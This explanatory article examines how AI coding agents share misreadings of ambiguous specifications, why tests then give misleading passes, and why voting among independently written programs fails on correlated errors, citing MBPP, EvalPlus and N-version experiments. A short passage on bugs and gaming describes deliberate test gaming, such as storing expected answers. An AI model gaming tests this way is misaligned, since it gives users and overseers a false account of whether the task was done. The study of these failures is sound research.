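# Shared specification ambiguity and misleading test passes in AI agents

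## What a specification leaves open and what a test can check

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to write software and run commands for a user. The usual check on its work is a test, which runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected result. Shared specification ambiguity arises when the user's description fits more than one program and several agents choose the same wrong one. Sometimes the agent that writes the tests chooses it too. The programs then produce the same outputs and pass the tests, even though they aren't what the user meant. Most of the evidence comes from code generation, because researchers can run two programs on the same input and compare the outputs.

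*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, which interprets the available information and proposes actions, and a harness, the software that assembles the model's input text and manages its use of tools. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model picks a tool, receives its output, and then calls another tool, asks the user a question or returns a final answer. Nothing in this cycle requires the model to ask a question, so an agent can go from an unclear request to a finished program without asking one.

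### Specification, intent and reading

The specification is the text, examples and interfaces that describe what an agent should build. Intent is the behaviour the user wants, whether or not the specification includes it. Huang and colleagues divide intent into the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do along the way. In one of their tasks, an agent that sets every directory permission correctly can still violate the intent by opening an off-limits source of credentials.

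A reading is one definite behaviour that is consistent with the specification. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, represent the feasible readings of a description d as a set of programs, I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}. The set includes the intended program, written P₀ here. The description is underspecified when the set contains programs that behave differently.

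Taken literally, that definition covers almost every request, since a sentence or two of English rarely settles what happens on an empty list or a negative number. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower criterion for descriptions of research methods. A description is not ready for coding if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the method itself, with no evidence for which choice the author intended. Routine engineering details do not count. Ma, Zhao and colleagues warn that the code may work but implement a different method. Their criterion is more useful, but it depends on what counts as a material difference, and often only the user can say which differences matter.

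She and her colleagues also note that a request can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. For example, a request for "the latest report" is clear in a folder that holds only one report.

### Ambiguity, incompleteness and contradiction

Requirements engineers have long sorted faulty descriptions into three kinds, and *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) applies these to code generation. Several examples below come from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 short Python tasks gathered from crowdworkers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021).

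- Ambiguity: a stated element has several meanings. An MBPP task asks for "the number of squares in a rectangle", which could mean the unit squares of a grid or squares of every size. For a grid of two by three the answers are 6 and 8.
- Incompleteness: an element is missing. "Write a function that takes a list and returns a sorted version" leaves out the direction of the sort.
- Contradiction: two stated elements conflict. An invented case would be "sort the list in ascending order, so that [1, 3, 2] becomes [3, 2, 1]".

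Strictly speaking, no program satisfies a contradictory description. Each reading of it keeps one of the conflicting statements and drops the other.

Larbi and colleagues show all three faults on a single MBPP task, which asks for the volume of a triangular prism. From the original description, a model produced a correct function. When the word "triangular" was removed, the model's function took the area of the base as an input instead of computing it. An ambiguous version described a three-sided form stretched across a distance, and the resulting function computed the area of a triangle instead of a volume. The contradictory version mixed a code output with a textual formula, and the function returned both. The model filled the gap each time, and none of the programs crashed for lack of information.

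The three kinds are not sharply separated, and authors use the terms differently. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of software engineering agents, reserves "underspecificity" for missing information and treats ambiguity as a related but separate problem. She et al. treat ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context. Richter and Papadakis use underspecification for all three. Their usage is the most convenient here because an agent can settle on a wrong reading in any of the three cases.

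These faults appear even when people try to avoid them. Austin and colleagues told their crowdworkers to write descriptions that a human could turn into code without clarification. Some tasks still lacked detail, some were somewhat ambiguous, and some had tests that expected an operation nobody would guess, such as converting a decimal number to a whole one before returning it. They edited and pruned part of the collection down to 426 hand-checked questions. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% with the original wording to 79% with the edited wording. The editing also tidied up odd function signatures, so not all of that gain comes from removing ambiguity.

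A later estimate is higher. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that SpecFix, a tool that repairs ambiguous task descriptions, found actionable ambiguity in 43.58% of benchmark descriptions. Ma and colleagues confirmed gaps that mattered for implementation in seven of 24 research proposals that a language model had written and people had chosen to carry out. Everyday requests to coding agents are probably no clearer than benchmark tasks, whose writers knew that the answers would be graded.

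### What a passing test establishes

Every test needs a test oracle, meaning whatever supplies the expected result. In MBPP, the oracle for each problem is the crowdworker who wrote the description, a solution and three test cases. An oracle can also be a second program. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduces EvalPlus, a system that generates many new inputs, runs a reference solution on each, and takes that solution's output as the correct answer. A third kind of oracle is a general rule that any correct output must obey.

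Suppose a program P goes through a test suite with a set of inputs T, and the oracle gives the expected result O(x) for each input x. If every test passes, then P(x) = O(x) for every x in T. That is all the pass establishes. Two further conditions have to hold before it says anything about whether the agent chose the reading the user meant:

1. The expectation matches the intent, so that O(x) = P₀(x) for every x in T.
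2. The inputs separate the readings. For every rival reading that behaves differently from P₀, T contains at least one input on which the two give different outputs.

If condition 1 fails, a program that follows the wrong reading can pass while the intended program fails. If condition 2 fails, both programs can pass. In either case, the test can produce a misleading pass, which is a pass for a program that does not do what the user meant.

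Adding more inputs helps only with condition 2. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python tasks, from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the measured pass rates then fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Many programs had therefore passed only because the original inputs were too few or too simple. But all the new expected results came from the reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found that some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong. Where a reference solution departs from the intent, the added tests repeat its mistake.

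Oracles based on rules have the same limit. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* warns that when the developer and the model both miss an edge case, the unit test passes and the code stays broken. It recommends property-based testing, in which a tool runs the program on thousands of random inputs and checks a rule on each output. Its sample rule for a sorting function is that no element may be larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list would pass this test, because the rule doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

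### Two readings of "the maximum value"

Task 294 in MBPP asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes types such as integers, decimal numbers and text. The description gives no rule for comparing them, so the answer could even be the text that comes last in alphabetical order. Richter and Papadakis gave the task repeatedly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. Each time, the resulting program returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the developers' tests expect the largest integer. The same study found that models settled on one wrong behaviour in over 10% of MBPP tasks.

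Two made-up lists show when a test can distinguish the two readings. In [3, "apple", 12, 7], the largest number and the largest integer are both 12, so the readings agree. In [3, "apple", 12.5, 7], the largest number is 12.5 but the largest integer is 7, so the readings differ.

| Test input | Expected result | Program returning the largest number | Program returning the largest integer (intended) |
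|---|---|---|---|
| [3, "apple", 12, 7] | 12 | passes | passes |
| [3, "apple", 12.5, 7] | 7 | fails, returns 12.5 | passes |
| [3, "apple", 12.5, 7] | 12.5 | passes | fails, returns 7 |

The test in the top row gives the largest-number program a misleading pass. Its expected result is correct under the developers' intent, but both readings give that result for this input. The test in the middle row exposes the misreading. The bottom row shows the test an agent would write if it read the task as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its input separates the two readings, but its expected result follows the misreading. The wrong program therefore gets a misleading pass and the right program fails, so a developer who trusted the test would change correct code to make it match the misreading.

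A test separates the two readings only if the largest number in the list is a decimal. If the second list contained 1.5 instead of 12.5, both programs would return 7. A tester who has not thought of the second reading has no particular reason to make the largest number a decimal.

The model's reading is arguably the better one. Asked for the maximum of 3, 12.5 and 7, most people would answer 12.5, and nothing in the description rules out decimals. Benchmark researchers treat the original benchmark's behaviour as the intent by convention, and the result is sometimes odd. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that vague descriptions lead evaluators to misjudge capable models as incapable. The model is not to blame for the mismatch, and this is a reason for caution with benchmark figures, since some recorded failures are departures from a peculiar reference solution. But a user who needed an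 integer still receives a program that returns 12.5, and asking the same model again produces the same program.

### Misreadings, bugs and gaming

Wrong code can also pass its tests for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. With an ordinary bug, the code doesn't do what the coder understood the specification to require. Liu and colleagues describe a ChatGPT program that was meant to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order, but the program still passed HumanEval's original tests.

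Deliberate gaming of tests means writing code to pass the checks rather than to do the task, for instance by storing the expected answers. Austin and colleagues saw an early form of this in occasional solutions that repeated the answers shown in the prompt, though one cannot tell from such output whether the repetition was deliberate.

When agents share a misreading of the specification, the program correctly implements that misreading on every input, and the other agents' programs or tests follow it too. This can happen without any cheating or coding error.

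The same distinction applies to agents' work outside programming. She and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent instead sends that person $30. The instruction was clear and the action contradicts it, so this is a plain error. In another case, the user tells the agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. Paying is one possible reading of "handle", but so are rejecting the request and reporting it to the user. She and colleagues class both cases as failures of alignment with the user's intent and distinguish them from malicious behaviour.

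The three also need different checks. Carefully comparing the program with the description is enough to expose the sorting bug, because the description asks for sorted output. Testing the program on new inputs exposes stored answers. A misreading can survive both checks, because the program is consistent with the description and gives sensible answers on new inputs. The program will keep passing as long as the person or agent supplying the expected results reads the description the same way.

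## How one model settles on a single wrong reading

Giving a model the same description several times might expose a misreading. A language model picks each piece of its output at random, weighted by probabilities, so it can write a different program each time. If a description has two readings, one would expect some programs to follow each. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a coding system built on this expectation. The system samples several programs, runs them on the same inputs and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, it asks the user a question, such as whether a sort should be ascending or descending. If they match, it treats the description as clear.

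Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, express this rule as a formula. Put programs that behave alike into one group, and let m(c | d) be the probability that the model, given description d, writes a program in group c. The semantic entropy of the description is then

SE(d) = −Σ m(c | d) log m(c | d), summed over all groups c.

SE(d) is zero when one group has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out across groups. Under the rule, a description is ambiguous when SE(d) > 0.

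Jia and colleagues also found an exception to the rule. A task asked for a program to delete "repeating" connections from a network. That could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the later ones. A worked example in the description fitted only the first reading. They sampled 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in late 2024. All 20 kept the first copy and failed the worked example, yet the estimated entropy was zero. The model consistently wrote the correct program once the description said to keep only connections that appear exactly once, so it was able to write the program but had misread the request.

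*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) proves that disagreement between programs is still good evidence of error. Let E be the probability that a sampled program gives a wrong output on a randomly drawn input, and D the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on it. When two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so D ≤ 2E. But a low D does not guarantee a low E. If every program gives the same wrong output on every input, then E = 1 and D = 0. In the paper's experiments with 16 models, disagreement appeared in 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of such tasks in HumanEval, so about a third of the tasks with errors showed no disagreement.

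### Benign and detrimental collapse

Those were ordinary benchmark prompts, whereas Richter and Papadakis tested whether deliberately unclear prompts make a model's programs disagree. They start from the set of feasible readings I(d), which contains the intended program P₀. Two programs P and P′ are equivalent on a set of test inputs T if P(x) = P′(x) for every x in T. Semantic clustering groups equivalent programs together, and each cluster stands for one reading. As with ordinary tests, this separates two readings only if T contains an input on which their outputs differ.

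A model has collapsed on a description if its programs all fall into one cluster although I(d) contains more than one reading. The collapse is benign if that cluster contains P₀. In detrimental semantic collapse, the cluster does not contain P₀, so all the sampled programs behave alike and all are wrong. Both kinds produce a single cluster, so distinguishing them requires an oracle.

### The test with deliberately unclear prompts

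Richter and Papadakis used three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They took tasks from three benchmarks. MBPP+ has 378 MBPP tasks and HumanEval+ has the 164 HumanEval tasks, both with the larger EvalPlus test suites. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems, and they used 182 that appeared after the models' training data ended.

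Each benchmark also had an unclear version. For MBPP, Larbi and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rewrite every description in three ways, making it ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewrites and judged that 85% were natural and 93% contained the intended fault. The team then corrected the rest by hand. The unclear HumanEval and LiveCodeBench prompts came from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, which used GPT-5-mini to delete one explicit requirement from each description.

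By default, Richter and Papadakis sampled ten programs per prompt and clustered them by their outputs on the benchmark's own test inputs. They kept the original benchmark's expected results, even for the rewritten prompts. The programs in a cluster therefore all pass or all fail.

On average, the expectation held. Inconsistency, the chance that two of a model's programs differ on a random test input, rose by a factor of 2.79 on the unclear prompts. That figure seems to describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, found a similar rise with older models and their own ambiguous rewrites of HumanEval. They sampled five programs per prompt and counted how many pairs differed in which tests they passed. The share rose from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. Even on ambiguous prompts, then, most pairs had the same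 test results. (This measure misses some disagreement, because two programs can fail the same test with different outputs.)

The averages combine tasks where all the sampled programs behaved the same way with tasks where they often differed. Ten samples showed only one behaviour on 50.3% to 73.0% of the unclear MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of fault. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ambiguous prompts, the share was 59.8%. Its average inconsistency on those prompts was 15.8%, all from the other 40% of tasks, where two programs differed on about 39% of inputs on average.

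Much of this agreement was on wrong behaviour. Detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the unclear MBPP tasks, against 10% to 11% with the original prompts, though Richter and Papadakis elsewhere put the original rate at 10% to 16%. The increase ranged from 1.45 to 5.53 times. Their results for GPT-4.1-mini allow a comparison by type of prompt:

| Unclear prompts | All ten programs alike | All alike and wrong | All alike and wrong on the original prompts | Share of agreeing sets that are wrong |
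|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 11.1% | 46% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 11.1% | 58% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 87% |
| HumanEval+, one requirement deleted | 76.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench, one requirement deleted | 53.3% | 31.9% | 32.4% | 60% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. When ten programs agreed, they were usually right on HumanEval tasks but wrong nearly half the time on ambiguous MBPP tasks.

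Ambiguity probably lowers scores less on HumanEval because its prompts keep their worked examples. One task asks for a number to be inserted between every two consecutive elements of a list. The ambiguous version only says to insert the number into the list, but it still includes an example in which [1, 2, 3] and 4 give [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. Most of the ambiguous MBPP prompts have no comparable example. With ambiguous prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first-attempt success rate fell from 92.9% to 87.9% on HumanEval and from 79.7% to 44.0% on MBPP.

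### Misreading or difficulty

These rates can include failures other than misreadings. The formal definition of collapse requires a description with more than one feasible reading, but the count includes every task on which all the programs behave alike and fail. If a model makes the same error in a hard algorithm ten times, the task counts even if its description was clear.

On the original prompts, detrimental collapse was most common on LiveCodeBench, at 18% to 32% of tasks. Deleting a requirement barely changed that rate, multiplying it by 0.92 to 1.00, so the deletion doesn't explain most of the uniform failures on this benchmark. The obvious explanation is difficulty, since the problems are hard even though their descriptions are long and detailed.

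Still, many of the LiveCodeBench prompts may have stayed clear, so the result doesn't show that ambiguity is harmless in hard tasks. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive" integers in which no two elements add up to k. The unclear version drops the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, this version has no answer because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily low. But the sample results, 18 for one input and 3 for another, rule out negative and repeated numbers, so a careful reader can recover the original problem. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* also reports that deletions fixed some programs and broke others, so a small net change on LiveCodeBench can hide many changes in both directions. Across ten models and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, a deletion turned an average of 38.7 passing solutions per model into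 failures and 29.4 failures into passes. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, the averages were 24.0 and 4.7.

Nobody could work out the intended answer to some of the contradictory MBPP prompts. Larbi and colleagues' examples include a request for the n smallest items in a dataset that should "return one item only", and one for the first duplicate in an array that ends "return last one". The tests still expect the n smallest items and the first duplicate. Nothing in the wording favours those answers, and a programmer who took the second half of each sentence as a correction of the first would also fail. Some incomplete prompts have the same problem. One original task asks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit, but its incomplete version asks only whether they differ. A program that checks whether the numbers are unequal does what the prompt asks and fails the tests. The 49.7% for contradictory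 prompts is best read as the share of prompts on which the model gave one answer without showing any sign of the conflict. It is a poor measure of how well the model understands requests.

That leaves the ambiguous MBPP prompts as the fairest test. Only the wording differs from the original prompts; the tasks, tests and model are the same, so the programming is no harder. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of detrimental collapse rose from 11.1% to 23.0%, and the 12-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much unclear wording adds. However, Larbi and colleagues point out that rewriting a familiar task may also stop a model from recognising a problem it saw in training, which would lower its score even if the new wording were clear.

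The original 11.1% is harder to divide into misreadings and ordinary errors. It amounts to 42 of 378 tasks, and Richter and Papadakis don't report how many are of each kind. It includes real misreadings, such as the "maximum value" task, where the tests require the largest integer. They name 12 MBPP tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, but only as examples.

### Why one reading dominates

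A model can write ten matching programs without being certain of its reading. Suppose it follows one reading with probability q each time, independently of its other attempts. All ten programs then follow that reading with probability q¹⁰, which is about one in a thousand for q = 0.5, 35% for q = 0.9, and passes one half at roughly q = 0.93. Jia and colleagues found that, given an instruction to swap the case of letters and replace vowels, DeepSeek-V3 followed the wrong reading in 90% of its programs and the right one in 10%. At that rate, ten sampled programs would all follow the wrong reading about a third of the time.

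Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much agreement on wrong answers such a fixed preference can account for. "Preference" here only means that a model gives one answer to a question more often than the others. They used exam questions instead of code: GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition with open numerical answers. Each run consisted of 32 or 50 answers by one model to one question. Their method has four steps:

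1. Find the runs in which the most common answer was wrong, and measure what share of the answers agreed with it.
2. Estimate the model's accuracy and its preferences among the wrong answers to that question, using only its other runs on the same question.
3. Simulate new runs by drawing answers independently with those probabilities.
4. Measure the agreement in the simulated runs that also came out wrong, and divide it by the agreement in the real ones.

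A result near 1 means that a fixed preference for each question is enough to produce the observed agreement. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the result was close to 1 on both exams. For three GPT-4.1 models, it was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. A simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly produced only 0.34 to 0.55 for the same GPT-4.1 models. The preferences also vary by question. When Zhang and colleagues simulated GPT-4.1 with one average preference for all the AIME questions, agreement was less than a quarter of what question-specific preferences produced.

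So repeated samples can agree on a wrong answer because each one comes from the same lopsided probabilities. The unexplained part for GPT-4.1 may simply reflect differences in prompts, since 53 people each wrote their own and a preference can shift with the prompt. The result may not apply to code. The questions were hard but not ambiguous, and nobody has repeated the analysis on unclear programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues also measured the preference without finding out where it comes from, as they acknowledge.

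Sampling temperature can strengthen a model's existing preference for one reading. This setting, written τ, changes the model's probabilities before it draws the next piece of text. An option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ), so any value below 1 favours the likelier option. Suppose a single word decides between two readings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At τ = 0.8, the setting that Richter and Papadakis used, the first rises to 0.94, and the chance that ten programs all follow the same reading rises from 35% to 54%. At τ = 0.2, the second reading practically disappears. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because it never changes which reading is likelier, and Richter and Papadakis still found detrimental collapse at τ = 1.

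The source of this preference is mostly conjecture, but the most likely one is convention in the training data. Python's standard sorting function sorts in ascending order by default, so a model that has seen it used many times would probably do the same when a request leaves out the direction. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* offers indirect evidence that familiar wording can lead a model to a stock solution. One contest problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The right method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path. When the prompt included an upper limit on road lengths, a model subtracted the longest single road instead and got 14 where the answer was 11. When the limit was removed, it used the right method. Function names matter too. On HumanEval, rewording the descriptions lowered the score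 of the small model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by 3.1 percentage points, and giving the functions less familiar names lowered it by another 9.1.

These experiments provide only suggestive evidence about collapse. Each model wrote one program per prompt, at temperature zero, and the errors were more often wrong algorithms than wrong readings. People who inspected the programs attributed the bad solutions to memorisation, but nobody traced them to training data. Richter and Papadakis observe that collapse also occurs on LiveCodeBench problems that are too new for the models to have seen. This rules out memory of those exact problems, but not habits the models learned from similar ones.

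In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe models that settle on one meaning of a disputed term such as "hate speech", and attribute this to pressures in how companies train and deploy the models. Their argument is conceptual and rests on examples. Richter and Papadakis leave the cause of collapse open. They looked only at finished programs, which can't show whether a model never detects the second reading or detects it and still implements the first.

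Researchers can check the explanation from convention by comparing models from different companies. Companies train their models on much of the same public code, so if common conventions produce the preference, these models should often choose the same wrong reading.

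## Why different agents make the same mistake

Few experiments directly test whether different models misread an ambiguous description in the same way. But since the 1970s, software engineers have asked more broadly whether programs written separately from one specification fail on the same inputs, and in 2026 researchers studied this question with AI agents.

The question comes from N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams build a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The system runs every version on each input and takes the majority output, so one team's mistake does no harm if the other teams got that input right.

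If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, then at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The rate can be much higher if the failures are correlated, meaning that the versions fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people working separately still tend to make the same mistakes, but nobody had designed an experiment to measure this. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California,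 Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal.

The program was part of an imaginary missile defence system. It read radar points, evaluated 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each student received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing decimal numbers. Each finished program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and every student got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the 241 true-or-false outputs for each input with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

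Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. To see how often they should have failed together, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢP₀ / (1 − pᵢ), summed over all versions.

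The chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁. If versions failed independently, this would come to about 127 cases in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with its recent successor. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. Three or more versions failed in 704 of those cases, and eight failed at once on two inputs. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the excess.

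One such fault concerned three points on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the computer rounds.

In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the common faults in their experiment involved ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification. They had reason to be confident, since an earlier experiment had used the same problem and they had rewritten the specification to remove the ambiguities it exposed. If a student's question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, but it does little to show that ambiguity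 is the cause.

Avizienis and several former students disputed the result, arguing that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a later NASA study of 20 programs, developed with a method close to the one their critics favoured, had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. They also reported that voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004, about a seventeenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001.

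### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written independently can fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this. The model covers the whole population of programs that people might write to a given specification, and t(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x. A program picked at random then fails with probability E[t(x)], where E is the average over the inputs that occur in use.

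Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input x, each fails with probability t(x), and because the picks are independent, both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

E[t(x)²] = (E[t(x)])² + Var(t(x)).

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of t(x), which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Variance can't be negative, so two randomly chosen programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only when practically every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications. They also pointed out that a low failure rate doesn't make failures independent, because even rare failures can occur on the same few inputs.

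The model does not require communication, copying or common education. Zhang and colleagues found something similar within a single AI model, where fixed preferences on each question explained much of the agreement between separate samples.

Ambiguity is one reason some inputs are harder than others. A capable agent rarely fails on an input for which every reading of the specification gives the same output. When the readings give different outputs, t(x) includes every agent that chose a wrong reading, however well it programs. Suppose 10% of inputs are ambiguous in this way, 90% of agents misread the specification on those inputs, and no agent fails on any others. On average, one agent then fails on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of inputs, and two agents fail together on 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%, ten times the 0.81% expected if their failures were independent.

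Voting among three agents fails when at least two are wrong, which on input x has probability 3t(x)²(1 − t(x)) + t(x)³. For t(x) = 0.9 that is 97.2%, so the majority fails on 9.72% of all inputs, which is worse than one agent alone. In about a quarter of such groups, one agent reads the specification correctly and the other two outvote it.

The effect depends on how many agents misread the ambiguous region:

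| Agents that misread the region | One agent fails | Two agents fail together | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 3.52% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 6% | 3.6% | 6.48% |
| 90% | 9% | 8.1% | 9.72% |

Voting reduces errors on inputs where fewer than half the agents are wrong and increases them where more than half are. Adding agents strengthens both effects. In the 90% example, the failure rate of the vote rises towards 10% as the group grows, because the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong on every ambiguous input.

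Even when voting helps, assuming that versions fail independently can lead to using far too few of them. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average failure rate was two in ten thousand and no input made more than 10% of programs fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

They also gave an example in which 60% of programs failed on some inputs, and called it "perhaps highly unlikely". That may have been fair for human programmers working from a carefully checked document. It is less so for repeated samples from one model, which can follow a wrong reading even more often, as DeepSeek-V3's did in Jia and colleagues' letter-swapping task. We don't yet know whether t(x) gets that high across different models.

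### The experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study used the original specification word for word, along with 15 worked examples and the comparison function. Each of 23 models, running in one of five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, giving 69 configurations with one program each.

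Forty-eight programs passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of the others, 12 were never produced in the required form, five crashed and only four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 passing programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven made no errors, but 21 failed at least ten times. Most of those 21 failed on around 400 inputs, and 200 random tests would catch a program with that failure rate only about 8% of the time.

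Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The gap is much wider within each language, with 419 shared failures in each, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs were programs with different harnesses or languages.

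The published totals also suggest that more than a third of the admitted programs shared one fault. If 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others share ten further failures, the total is 429. The 48 programs can form 17,296 groups of three, of which 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 and another 46 contain both of the other two. The majority vote would therefore sometimes fail in 5,452 groups, with an average of 130.99 failures across all groups. Both figures match the published results exactly.

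Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful despite the correlation. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

Much of the drop in the mean comes from that one bad program. It accounts for more than half of all individual failures, and voting nearly always removes its peculiar errors. Without it, the average program failed 173 times and the average group, calculated as above, failed 123 times. Voting is good at discarding a mistake that only one program makes, but it helped much less on the 419 shared failures, where 37.5% of programs and 31% of groups were wrong. If seven more programs had contained the same fault, a majority of the 48 would have been wrong on those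 inputs, and voting would have made the results worse.

### A wrong circle and an ambiguous angle

The fault behind the largest cluster lies in two of the 15 launch conditions. Both depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program has to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

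The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains all of them, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the larger circle reports that they don't.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this is too strong for the circle fault. The question of whether three points fit inside a circle of radius 6 has one correct answer, and nothing in it suggests that the circle must pass through all three. The agents understood what to compute but used a formula that works only for some triangles. A fuller explanation in the specification might have prevented the mistake, but by supplying missing geometry rather than resolving an ambiguity.

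Two other conditions are a better example of ambiguity. They test whether the angle formed by three points differs enough from a straight line. The specification leaves open whether a program should measure the interior angle, which is at most 180 degrees, or the angle on the other side, which can be larger. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the supplied comparison function treats two numbers as equal when they differ by only a small fraction of their size, and the same gap is a smaller fraction of a larger number, so the two methods can give different answers when an angle is extremely close to the threshold. The reference program used the interior angle, and some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other one.

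Both methods are consistent with the text, so this counts as underspecification. But it affected few programs, probably the two that share ten failures, which would make ambiguity responsible for about ten of the 429 coincident failures. This is an inference, because Ron and colleagues don't give a count for each fault. The ambiguity also matters little in practice, because a user is unlikely to care which way the program decides when an angle is almost exactly on the threshold.

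The students in 1986 had trouble at nearly the same place. Comparing cosines instead of angles is also harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong after rounding. Knight and Leveson attributed the error to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and explicitly ruled out the specification as the cause, whereas Ron and colleagues attribute a similar discrepancy to the specification. Both explanations are defensible. A requirement to use a particular comparison function arguably implies that programmers should compare the angles themselves, but it leaves open which of two angles they should use.
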